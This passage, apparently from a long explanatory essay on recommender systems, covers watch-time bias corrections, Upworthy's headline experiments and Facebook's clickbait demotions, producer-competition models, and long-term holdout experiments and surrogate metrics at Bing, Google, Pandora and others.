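Dividing watch time by the video's length corrects the bias toward long videos but introduces one toward short videos. Someone who watches 12 seconds of a 15-second clip has completed 80% of it, while someone who watches a minute of a two-minute video has completed only 50%.

Zhan and colleagues instead compared each view with other views of videos of similar length. Their method has three steps:

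1. Sort the past views by the length of the video and divide them into groups of equal size.
2. Replace each watch time with its rank within the group, as a number between 0 and 1. If a 12-second view of a 15-second clip is longer than 70% of the views in its group, its label is 0.7. If a 30-second view of a two-minute video is longer than only 40% of the views in its group, its label is 0.4.
3. Train one model on all the groups to predict these ranks. To estimate the watch time for a new viewer and video, predict the rank and look up the number of seconds it corresponds to in that video's group.

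In step 2, the 12-second view becomes stronger evidence of interest than the 30-second one, so the model no longer learns that long videos are interesting just because they are long. But step 3 converts the prediction back into seconds, so a long video still gets a higher predicted watch time than a short one with the same rank. Zhan and colleagues wanted to keep this advantage because people do spend longer on longer videos.

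With too few groups, each one mixes videos of very different lengths, and with too many, each has too little data to give reliable ranks. On 1.3 billion views from Kuaishou, about 30 groups worked best. The model then ordered roughly 71% of pairs of views correctly by watch time, compared with 68% for a model trained directly on seconds and 69% for a version of YouTube's weighted regression. YouTube's method was at a disadvantage because a feed that plays videos automatically has no unclicked showings. Zhan and colleagues had to count the longest 40% of views as clicks, and with so many "clicks" the odds are a poor estimate of watch time.

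They then tested the method live for 24 hours, giving each version to 5% of Kuaishou's users, more than 15 million people. Watch time was 0.746% higher than with the model trained on seconds, about seven times the usual gain from a new ranking method at the company. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. Since watch time was also the measure of success, the gain doesn't show that viewers preferred what they saw.

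*Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) identifies a further limit of comparing ranks, which is that everyone who watches a clip to the end gets the same high label, although some are far more likely than others to press "like." It proposes estimating how long each person would have kept watching if the video had been long enough.

### What short-video platforms found in 2025 and 2026

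Watch time matters even more in feeds such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts, where the next video starts by itself and users rarely press a button. In *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) at TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, compared each view with other people's views of the same video and with the same person's views of videos of similar length. A view longer than 84% of the views in each set gets a combined score of about 0.92, higher than 0.84 because two signs of interest are better evidence than one. In a live test, this method raised watch time by 0.32% and lowered the video skip rate by 0.86%.

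Ranking a view only against other views of the same video also discards information, because every video then has an average score of one half, whether most people loved it or most skipped it. Some videos are popular because they are good, but Liu and colleagues treat popularity as a distortion to remove.

Correcting for length and habit also can't detect viewing that people regret. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) studied videos that users had reported as unwanted, and some viewings lasted longer than the video. Users may have spent a few of the extra seconds looking for the report button while the clip repeated, but a system that counts only time would still record strong interest. YouTube later began using surveys to find out which viewing people valued. Li, He and colleagues at Kuaishou also call clicks and watch time only indirect proxies for satisfaction in *Towards End-to-End Alignment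 of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026).

In *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), Chang, Montazer and colleagues tried to infer from people's behavior on YouTube Shorts how much they enjoyed the videos. They point out that someone may watch for a long time out of pleasure or passivity, and may leave quickly because they already got what they wanted. One part of their model predicts each reaction using only the video's length, the user's habits and the circumstances of the session. The other part tries to explain the difference between the predicted and actual reactions, using three numbers for each viewing: how much the person watched, how actively they responded, and whether the response was positive or negative. If three people watch a long video to the end, and one scrolls on, one likes it and one dislikes it, their watch time is the same but the model can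 tell them apart.

The final ranking score leaves out how actively people respond, because the researchers count pressing buttons as evidence of enjoyment only when the reaction is positive. In tests on past data, the new model predicted likes and dislikes better than YouTube's existing one. It did better on videos longer than a minute and worse on shorter ones, which the researchers take as a sign that the old model had relied on shortcuts, such as the fact that people finish short videos more often. In a 14-day live test, the new model raised YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%. The paper does not define this metric, so it is unclear whether the gain reflects what viewers told YouTube or another measure of their behavior.

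## Clickbait and the platforms' countermeasures, from 2013

After 2012, clicks mattered less on YouTube, but they still counted in Facebook's News Feed, the stream of posts that users see when they open the site. *News Feed FYI* (2014), a company announcement by El-Arini and Tang, explained that posts with many clicks reached more people and appeared higher up. Publishers can win clicks by making better articles, but rewriting the headlines is much cheaper. In Chapelle and Zhang's click model, a new headline can raise a link's attractiveness without raising its satisfaction. Clickbait is a headline that does this by withholding what the story is about or by exaggerating it. YouTube's reply girls had done much the same with thumbnails.

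### Upworthy's headline tests

Upworthy, a US website founded in 2012, found videos and articles that it considered worthwhile and gave them new headlines. In an early success, it retitled a video captioned with only the speaker's name, Zach Wahls, and his subject, family. The new title was "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video drew 17 million views, as Aubin Le Quéré and Matias recount in *When curiosity gaps backfire* (2025). At its height, the site averaged about 75,000 Facebook likes per post, roughly 12 times as many as any other news organization, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

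Upworthy chose its headlines by experiment. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the records and describes the procedure. Writers made several "packages" for each story, each with a headline and an image. The website showed every visitor one package at random and recorded whether they clicked. Editors watched the running totals, stopped the test when they were satisfied and usually published the winner. They didn't decide in advance how many visitors a test needed, so some packages probably won by chance. The tests also didn't measure whether readers liked the articles they opened.

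The archive covers 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, with 538 million showings and 8.2 million clicks. Because all the headlines in a test led to the same story, researchers can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the subject. For a story about a little girl and some cartoons, "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me" got clicks from 1.10% of visitors, a rate two-thirds higher than the 0.66% for a headline saying that her words revealed something troubling about the world.

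Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, took this example from the archive and analyzed 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines. They counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%, or 32 extra clicks per 100,000 showings. The gain is small for one story, but an editor can get it on every story without spending more.

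In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić and colleagues found that headlines got more clicks when they were longer, more general, or used "I", "he", "she" or "they", and fewer when they used "we". *The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2025) tested cues recommended by earlier research and by industry advice. The cues affected clicks, but the advice was sometimes wrong about the direction.

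Withholding information helped only up to a point. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias gave each headline a concreteness score from 0 to 5 by averaging ratings of its words. "Tomato" scores 5, "idea" scores 1.62, and names of people and places count as 5. The scores agreed fairly well with the judgments of 176 people (a correlation of 0.61). Across 8,977 comparisons, the effect of concreteness depended on how concrete the competing headlines were:

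| Average concreteness of the headlines in a test | Share of tests | Effect of a more concrete headline |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.58 | 8.7% | More clicks |
| 2.58 to 3.06 | About 40% | No clear effect |
| Above 3.06 | 50.9% | Fewer clicks |

Among the vaguest headlines, the model predicts a click-through rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a vaguer one. Among the most concrete, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the vaguer one. Upworthy's editors therefore had more to gain from vagueness in about half of their tests and from clarity in fewer than one in ten. The visitors had already come to a site known for vague headlines, so other audiences may tolerate less vagueness.

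The archive has one known fault. Between June 2013 and January 2014, a caching service probably showed everyone the same package for a while before switching to the next, so assignment was not truly random in 22% of the tests. Matias (2024) reported that teams who had published findings from the archive reran their analyses without those tests and that no result changed materially.

### The fall in traffic before Facebook's first measure

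Upworthy's monthly visitors peaked at 87 million in late 2013, then fell to 68 million in December, 49 million in January 2014 and about 20 million by November, according to NPR (2017). Most of this decline came before Facebook announced measures against clickbait headlines, though the company had changed its ranking in December 2013. Business Insider's *Facebook Changed How The News Feed Works* found that similar sites, such as Elite Daily and Distractify, also peaked in November 2013 and declined in December.

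Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal* was more cautious about the cause. Facebook sent Upworthy far fewer visitors in January than in December, but it still supplied about the same share of the site's traffic, so visits from elsewhere must have fallen in proportion. A change in the News Feed alone should have lowered Facebook's share, unless stories that spread less on Facebook also spread less everywhere else. Readers may have tired of the style. Robertson and colleagues found that click-through rates on Upworthy's own site declined substantially over the course of the tests, which supports this explanation, although the site's audience also changed. Upworthy's chief executive, Eli Pariser, told NPR that much of the decline came from Facebook wanting to promote its own content.

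### 2014: time away from Facebook

In August 2014, Facebook announced that it would show fewer clickbait headlines. In a survey, people had preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article 80% of the time. El-Arini and Tang described two measurements that would now affect ranking:

- **Time away.** If people who click a link tend to come straight back to Facebook, they probably didn't find what they wanted.
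- **Clicks compared with reactions.** If many people click a link but few like, comment on or share it, the article probably disappointed them. A link with 1,000 clicks and 10 comments looks worse on this measure than one with 300 clicks and 30 comments.

Both measurements were meant to estimate satisfaction from what users do after the click, much like YouTube's watch time. They have the same weakness, because a reader who gets the news in ten seconds looks like a reader who was fooled. Digiday warned at the time that the change could hurt publishers who deliver news efficiently. Comparing clicks with reactions also gave publishers, who were already collecting likes and comments, another reason to do so. Four months earlier, Facebook had acted against posts that begged for likes (The Next Web, 2014).

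Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologized in March 2015, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and the site turned to producing original stories. Ingram (2015) pointed out in *Upworthy pivoted, and you’ll never guess what happened next* that other publishers had by then copied its headlines. Many publishers, including Upworthy, later turned to a different ranking signal, moving into video because Facebook's feed favored it, according to Nieman Lab.

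Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), writing for Facebook in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, said that the 2014 change had helped but that publishers still relied on clickbait and users still complained. Facebook was receiving thousands of complaints a day, according to Reuters' *Facebook's News Feed to show fewer 'clickbait' headlines* (2016).

### 2016 and 2017: classifying the headline itself

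In August 2016, Facebook began to judge headlines as well as how readers responded to them. Its staff reviewed tens of thousands of headlines and labeled as clickbait those that withheld information needed to understand the story, as in "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…", or exaggerated the story, as in "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" A system then learned which phrases were common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, much as an email filter learns to recognize spam. Websites and Facebook Pages that consistently used such headlines appeared lower in the feed until they stopped.

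This brought back something like the search engines' relevance raters, since Facebook's staff now decided what counted as clickbait, whether or not people clicked on it and stayed. The journalist Will Oremus told Science Friday that Facebook had largely created the clickbait problem, because publishers had once earned their money from loyal subscribers and regular viewers. Filtering headlines did not restore that source of income.

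In May 2017, Facebook replaced its combined clickbait label with separate signals for headlines that withhold information and headlines that exaggerate. Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017) reported in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* that this detected clickbait better. For example, "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS…" withholds information, while a headline promising that ginger tea is the secret of everlasting youth exaggerates. Facebook also began to demote individual posts, so a publisher with a few bad headlines could lose reach on only those posts, and started testing the system in more languages.

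Neither announcement included a figure for how much clickbait had declined. Some outside evidence comes from a study of German newspapers, in which researchers trained a classifier on hand-labeled posts and applied it to all 856,252 Facebook posts by 37 newspapers from January 2013 to June 2017. The average probability that a post was clickbait rose from about 5% in 2013 to about 7% in late 2016. The 2014 change made no visible difference to this rise. After August 2016 the trend turned downward, though clickbait remained more common than before the 2014 change. The timing fits Facebook's 2016 measure, but the company was only starting to test the system in more languages in May 2017, so it probably didn't demote German headlines for most of the period after August 2016. Editors may have reacted to the announcement, or the decline may have had another cause.

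### December 2017: posts that beg for reactions

Besides writing clickbait headlines, publishers gamed the feed by asking for reactions directly, with posts such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Facebook called this engagement bait. Snopes (2017) listed some of the types Facebook named, including "vote baiting", which uses reactions as an informal poll, and "share baiting", which offers a contest entry or another inducement for sharing.

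Silverman and Huang (2017), in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, announced that the company had trained a model on hundreds of thousands of labeled posts to detect engagement bait and would demote the posts it flagged. Pages that used the tactic repeatedly would lose more reach. Requests for help, such as a missing-child notice or a question about travel, were exempt, although they also ask people to comment. Facebook later extended the rule to comments and to the soundtracks of videos. Weeks after the announcement, the company gave comments and shares more weight in its ranking, which increased the incentive to ask for them.

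*Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) estimates the effect on 136 news sites by comparing their visits from Facebook with their visits from Twitter, which had made no such change, between October 2017 and March 2018. After the demotion, visits from Facebook fell by 14% relative to visits from Twitter, but the estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant at the 5% level. The fall was concentrated in the most recently founded quarter of the sites, where the coefficients imply a drop of more than a third.

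Chiou and Tucker suggest that young sites, which lack an established readership, relied more on engagement bait. They didn't examine the posts, so this is a conjecture. They also split the sites by how well each was optimized for search engines. The better-optimized sites recovered in January, within weeks of the change, while the others did not. Those that recovered may have improved their posts or found another way around the ranking, but we can't tell which from visitor counts.

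### A model of producers competing for engagement

In each of these episodes, a platform changed its ranking and publishers changed what they made. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, modeled this as a game. Each producer makes one item and chooses its quality, q, and its amount of tricks, g. In the simplest version:

engagement = q + g

cost to the producer = q + γg

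benefit to the user = q − g/t + α

The constant γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so producers can raise engagement with less effort through tricks than through quality. The user's tolerance for tricks is t, and α is the benefit of an item that has neither quality nor tricks. Users refuse any item whose benefit is below zero. The platform shows the remaining item with the most engagement, and that item's producer earns 1.

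Tricks are easy to add, so a producer who wants to win adds them until the user is about to leave. To add more, the producer has to raise quality to compensate. The model's first result is therefore that the items with the most tricks also have the highest quality, which would explain why even good journalism comes with clickbait headlines.

The effect on users is easiest to see with two producers, free tricks (γ = 0), and t and α equal to 1. A producer who spends q on quality can add q + 1 in tricks, and the higher q wins. In equilibrium, meaning that neither producer can gain by changing plans, each picks q at random between 0 and 1. Spending q then beats the rival with probability q, so the expected winnings equal the cost whatever the producer spends. The higher of two such random numbers averages two-thirds. If the platform ranked by quality or chose at random, producers would have no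 reason to use tricks, and the averages would be:

| The platform chooses by | Quality of the item shown | Tricks | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Chance | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Engagement ranking produces as much quality as quality ranking does, but the tricks cancel the whole benefit to users. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users have the same tolerance and α is positive, engagement ranking is worse for users than random choice among producers who make no effort. If tolerance varies, either can be better for users. Engagement ranking can then even produce less engagement than quality ranking, because each producer targets one group of users and has little reason to invest in quality for so small an audience.

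The model also implies that making tricks take more effort can lower quality. With γ = 0.5, a producer competing in this way can reach a quality of at most one-third, down from 1, because the tricks needed to keep up with rivals use part of the budget. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since producers would waste less effort working them out. The result doesn't count against Facebook's demotions, which reduce the score that tricks earn and so bring the ranking closer to one based on quality.

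The model's main weakness is that its users know how good an item is before they open it, while clickbait works because real users don't. To apply the model to clicks, Immorlica and colleagues reinterpret its condition so that users quit the platform when the benefit falls below zero, a much slower check on producers than refusing a single item. Their test of the link between quality and tricks is also weak. Using a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, they treated an author's anger as the trick and the number of likes as quality, and found a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. But likes are themselves engagement, so angry tweets could collect more of them without being better.

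### AI-made filler in 2025 and 2026

Clickbait headlines were easy to produce, but each still needed an article or video behind it. Image and video generators made that content easy to produce too, and accounts began to post AI-made clips in bulk, which critics call "slop". In 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and classed 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown as AI slop. One new account is a small sample, but it shows what YouTube recommended to a viewer about whom it had almost no data.

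The platforms' rules mostly target repetition and copying, not the use of AI. In July 2025, YouTube renamed its rule against "repetitious content" as a rule against "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covers mass-produced videos. The rule governs which channels can earn money, so a video that breaks it can lose its advertising income and still appear in recommendations. The same month, Facebook said it would reduce the reach of accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's material and suspend their earnings. An AI-made clip can be new in every frame, so a check for copies may miss it, and if viewers watch it to the end, measures of time spent will favor it. In January 2026, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said the company was building on its systems against spam and clickbait to limit low-quality AI content.

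## Long-term holdout experiments and surrogate metrics, from 2015

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave users in one experiment very poor results. Compared with the control group, distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Microsoft's executives judged Bing by its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so by those measures the A/B test strongly supported keeping the bug.

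The users searched more because they hadn't found what they wanted. They clicked more ads because the ads looked better next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compared this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money at first but loses customers later.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

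Total queries equal the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session, where a session is a run of searches that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenters set the number of users in each group, so a test can't measure an effect on that number. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. Satisfied people come back more often, so sessions per user is the factor to increase, and Bing made it a key part of how it judged experiments.

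Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries. The bug raises queries per session to 2.2, for a total of 22. If the user gets fed up and cuts back to 8 sessions, the total drops to 17.6, but a two-week test will probably end before that happens. Microsoft later made Bing's results worse on purpose to see what would happen. Users put more effort into rephrasing queries and gradually came back less often, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which records what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities agreed on at a workshop.

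Kohavi and colleagues found that running a test for longer barely changed the margin of error for several of Bing's main metrics. They also warned against reading a trend into the first few days, when an effect that seems to be growing is often noise.

### Separating what users learn from what they see

Google's search ads team had a similar problem. Showing more ads raises revenue immediately, but people who keep seeing poor ads may stop clicking on ads at all. The team called this ads blindness, and called the opposite, a growing willingness to click, ads sightedness. A long A/B test measures the immediate effect and the learned one together. The immediate effect is usually much larger, and it shifts with the seasons and with every other change to the system, so it can hide the learned effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in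 ads*, wrote that they found it basically impossible to remove these shifts by statistical modeling. They changed the design of the experiment instead:

1. **Pre-period.** Both groups get the same system, which checks that they behave alike.
2. **Treatment period.** One group gets the new system and the other keeps the old one, usually for about three months. Nobody switches groups.
3. **Post-period.** Both groups get the same system again. Since they now see the same kind of pages, any difference in behavior comes from what the treated group learned.

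If the treated users click 1.86% of the ads in the post-period and the control users click 2.00%, long exposure has made the treated users 7% less willing to click.

The drawback is that the answer comes only at the end. To follow the learning as it happened, the team added a second experiment that showed the new system to a fresh random set of users each day, drawn from a large pool that almost always saw the old system. On any given day, the long-exposed users and that day's new users both see the new system, but only the long-exposed users have had time to adjust to it, so the difference between the two groups is the learned effect so far. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes LinkedIn's use of a similar design for ads in its feed.

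For ten different changes to Google's ads, the learned effect approached its final level along roughly the same kind of curve:

learned effect after t days = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

L is the final effect, which depends on the change, and k is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 5% on the first day, users eventually become 8% less willing to click, and half of that drop happens in the first 30 days.

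| Day | Drop in willingness to click | Revenue compared with the old system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +5.0% |
| 14 | 2.2% | +2.7% |
| 39 | 4.8% | 0% |
| 90 | 7.0% | −2.4% |
| Eventually | 8.0% | −3.4% |

A company that stopped the test after two weeks would keep the extra ads and lose money on them from the sixth week.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) reported in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked determined how their behavior changed. They measured quality by how relevant the ad was and how good the page it linked to was. Since both can be measured within days, Google could build a model that predicted the change in behavior without waiting for it. Each data point was a study of about three months, so the team had very little data and kept the model simple to avoid fitting noise. The model did not cover changes to the look of the page, whose effects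 the team found much harder to predict.

Google recognized users by cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser. One objection is that people who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues replied that there was no reason to expect this bias to correlate with ad quality. They had also checked, among other things, whether larger changes produced larger effects.

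In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to account for each ad's long-term effect. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and its team reported that this was good for both users and the business.

### Pandora's 21 months

Pandora, a US internet radio service, ran a larger test of how people react to ads, described in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024). From June 2014 to April 2016, it assigned almost 35 million listeners to groups that heard different numbers of ads. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, got 3, 4 or 6 breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. A control group of 10% kept the normal schedule. New listeners joined the groups in the same proportions, and Pandora phased in the changes over six weeks to avoid a sudden jump.

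Listeners often heard fewer ads than planned because Pandora didn't always have a suitable one to play. The researchers therefore compared the average number of ads that each group actually heard. If they had compared individuals, they might have mistaken other influences for the effect of the ads. For example, people in cities may hear more ads and also listen less for unrelated reasons.

| Group | Ads heard per hour | Hours listened in the final month (control = 100) | Days active in the final month (control = 100) |
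|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest ads (3 breaks, 1 ad each) | 2.7 | 101.8 | 101.7 |
| Control | 3.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Most ads (6 breaks, 2 ads each) | 5.0 | 97.1 | 97.4 |

Each extra ad per hour on Pandora cut listening by about 2.1%. Only 18% of that loss came from people listening less on the days they used it. Another 42% came from people using it on fewer days, and 40% from people who didn't listen at all in the final month.

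A 10% increase in ads cut listening by about 0.2% in the first month and 0.7% by the end of the experiment. The effect leveled off only after 12 to 15 months, so a test of a month or two would have underestimated it by a factor of about three. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, on a later 18-month experiment with more than seven million Pandora users, also found that listening took more than a year to settle. Sales of ad-free subscriptions, which rise when there are more ads, settled in under six months.

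The short test greatly misjudged the size of the effect, but it had the right sign from the start and may not have led to a bad decision. One more ad per hour is about 28% more advertising, while listening falls by 2%, so people would still hear about 25% more ads. Whether that is profitable depends on the price of ads and the value of the listeners who leave. Goli and colleagues don't pursue the question, because they had agreed with Pandora's management not to discuss what the company should do.

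### When the sign changes

In other long experiments, the short-term and long-term effects went in opposite directions. In an experiment that ran for more than a year, Facebook sent people only the notifications it considered relevant. At first these people spent less time on Facebook, but after a year they spent more than the control group. Sigerson and colleagues report the direction of these changes but not their size.

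In an experiment on content quality, YouTube demoted videos that it considered "trashy" or similar to tabloid news. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months they were watching more than a holdout group that YouTube kept on the old system. Facebook switched off many of the quality checks in its ranking for a random group of users. The checks that mattered most were those against clickbait and against pages made mainly to show ads. After a month, this group was seeing about 0.4% more posts, so a company relying on a one-month test would have removed the checks. After two years, the group was less active than everyone else.

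Instagram's work on notifications is weaker evidence, because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, didn't describe a test of comparable length. Its engineers stopped choosing the notifications people were most likely to tap and chose those that most changed what people did, since a notification adds nothing if the person would have done the same thing without it. Meta (2022) reported that this allowed Instagram to send substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (Meta, 2025) describes a later system that sends fewer and more varied notifications and gets a higher rate of engagement with them.

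Most of the workshop's experts thought that effects rarely change sign and that the literature exaggerates such reversals because they make better stories. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months. In 2012, Microsoft's researchers could not find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Most of the exceptions involve content quality, aggressive ways of making money in games, or certain pricing tests.

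The exceptions matter more than the average for judging whether engagement is a good guide to what people value. Many of the 95% were probably small changes to a largely unchanged product, whereas companies are most likely to trade users' trust for clicks when they change content quality. Two months is also short compared with Pandora's experiment. And at a company that runs 10,000 experiments a year, a 5% rate of wrong decisions would mean 500 wrong decisions.

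### What a holdout costs

A holdout can cover one change or all of them. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a group of Facebook users excluded from all of the company's tests. Comparing these users with everyone else shows the combined effect of thousands of small changes, which no single test can measure.

If the old system is worse, people in a long-term holdout get a worse product for as long as the experiment lasts, and some may leave. In the Pandora group with the most ads, about 2% fewer people were listening each week by the end. Engineers also have to keep the old system running alongside the new one.

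The difference between the groups also tends to blur over a long period. Pandora changed the number of ads only in its mobile app, so people who also listened on the website got the normal number there, which probably made the measured effect smaller. A company may keep improving the new system during the test, and the result then reflects a series of changes instead of the one the test was meant to study. A ranker that learns from behavior may also train on logs from both groups. Earlier experiments can affect later ones too. Kohavi and colleagues saw surprising effects disappear when they reran experiments, and they identified carryover from earlier experiments as a cause of misleading results.

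Hohnhold and colleagues also point out that an experiment that splits users can't measure how advertisers or publishers respond. When Facebook rewarded certain headlines, publishers wrote more of them, and users in a small holdout saw those headlines too. Comparing the holdout with other users would show how two rankings treat the same posts, but the larger effect may be on which posts get written.

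Finally, long-term experiments are slow. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, and if a team waited a year for each result, the product would have changed by the time the result arrived.

### The surrogate index

Companies therefore try to predict the long-term effect from surrogate metrics, which are short-term measurements that stand in for a later outcome. Doctors do the same when they use tumor size to judge a cancer drug before they know how long patients will live. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for combining several such metrics and the conditions under which it works.

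The method uses two sets of data. The first is the new experiment, which records who got the treatment and their short-term metrics, S, but not the long-term outcome, Y. The second is past data on people whose short-term metrics and long-term outcomes are both known. From the past data, the researcher fits the surrogate index, which is the expected long-term outcome for someone with given short-term metrics and background characteristics X:

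index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The researcher then calculates the index for everyone in the new experiment and subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's. In the simplest version, a linear one without background characteristics, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each short-term metric by that metric's weight in the past data and adding up the results:

predicted long-term effect = w₁ × (effect on S₁) + w₂ × (effect on S₂) + …

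Three assumptions have to hold for the prediction to be right:

- **Unconfoundedness.** The treatment is as good as random for people with the same background. An A/B test meets this condition by design.
- **Surrogacy.** The treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term metrics. Two people with the same metrics and background have the same expected future, whether or not they got the treatment.
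- **Comparability.** The link between the short-term metrics and the long-term outcome is the same in the past data as in the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job training program from the 1980s, because its records covered nine years. They treated the Riverside trial as the new experiment and set aside its long-term results. They fitted the index on 13,725 people in three other places. The program had raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. With six quarters of data, the index predicted 6.1 points. Assuming that the effect in the first six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because much of the early gain faded. With only one quarter of data, the index predicted 1.1 points, so the method depends on having the right short-term metrics.

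*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports similar success for revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from the actual effects. Using revenue from the first one to six months to choose which customers to target did not detectably beat the existing practice.

### When the treatment bypasses the surrogates

Suppose a platform tries a feed with more clickbait. It wants to know how many days people will be active in the sixth month, and it has two weeks of data on clicks and minutes. In past data, the best fit is:

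days active = 5 + 0.1 × (clicks per day) + 0.2 × (minutes per day)

| | Old feed | New feed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per day | 20 | 22 |
| Minutes per day | 30 | 31 |
| Predicted days active in month six | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| Actual days active in month six | 13.0 | 12.4 |

The index predicts a gain of 0.4 days. But people in the new feed also learn that its headlines mislead them, and their clicks and minutes in the first two weeks don't reflect this. They are active for one day less than people in the old feed with the same clicks and minutes, so the true effect is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 days. The prediction has the wrong sign whenever the effect that bypasses the surrogates is larger than the predicted effect and in the opposite direction.

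A company can't detect this mistake from the two data sets. Athey and colleagues prove that when one has the treatment but not the outcome, and the other has the outcome but not the treatment, no pattern in them can contradict the assumptions. They also prove that if the outcome can take any value, the data alone can't rule out any size of effect. A company can still assume a limit on the bypassing effect and calculate a range for the true effect. If it assumes a limit of one day in either direction, the true effect in this example lies between −0.6 and +1.4 days, so the company needs a longer test to choose between the feeds.

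Ranking changes usually have some long-term effect that bypasses the surrogate metrics. The workshop's experts point out that a permanent change keeps affecting people after the test ends, so their behavior in the first two weeks can't account for its whole effect.

Athey and colleagues describe a second kind of failure, in which clicks on an ad are the surrogate for purchases. If past ads were informative, people who clicked were interested in the product and often bought it. A clickbait ad gets clicks from people who aren't interested, so the index predicts sales that don't happen. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second surrogate reduces the error, as it did when YouTube started counting minutes watched as well as clicks.

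Hidden differences between people also distort the index. Someone with a lot of free time uses a platform heavily now and will probably still do so in six months. The index treats the current use as a cause of the later use, although getting a busy person to click more doesn't give them more free time. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases where such a trait is missing from the data. At Pandora, Goli and colleagues estimated the effect of ads with several standard methods that ignored the random assignment. Some estimates had the wrong sign, including one that predicted more ads would reduce subscriptions.

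The relationship between a surrogate metric and the long-term outcome can also break once a team starts to optimize the surrogate. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a company that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team can raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification that day, but there is no reason to expect this to change activity on day 60.

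### Learning from past experiments

A company that has kept results from many long experiments can treat each experiment, rather than each user, as a data point, with its short-term effects as the inputs and its long-term effect as the outcome. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that this is better than fitting an index to ordinary user data, because random assignment removes differences between users, such as how much free time they have. However, few companies have enough long experiments to do this. Companies also tend to stop tests that are going very badly or very well, so their archives contain mostly moderate effects.

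When short-term and long-term effects are measured on the same users, the same chance differences between groups affect both. In 100 experiments that change nothing, some treatment groups will happen to contain more heavy users, which raises both their clicks in week one and their activity in month three. Others will contain fewer, which lowers both. Short-term and long-term effects will therefore look strongly related across the experiments, although there are no effects at all. One solution is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and estimate the short-term effect from one half and the long-term effect from the other, so that the chance differences in the two estimates are independent.

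A simpler method often does about as well. The workshop's experts agreed that the short-term effect on the metric a company cares about is hard to beat as a predictor. For example, daily users in the first two weeks can be used to predict daily users later. The experts also distrusted elaborate indices, because a team that can't explain why an index moved won't act on it. Relying on the short-term effect is sound for the typical change, but it gives the wrong answer in the Facebook and YouTube cases, where time spent and watch time moved in the wrong direction at first.

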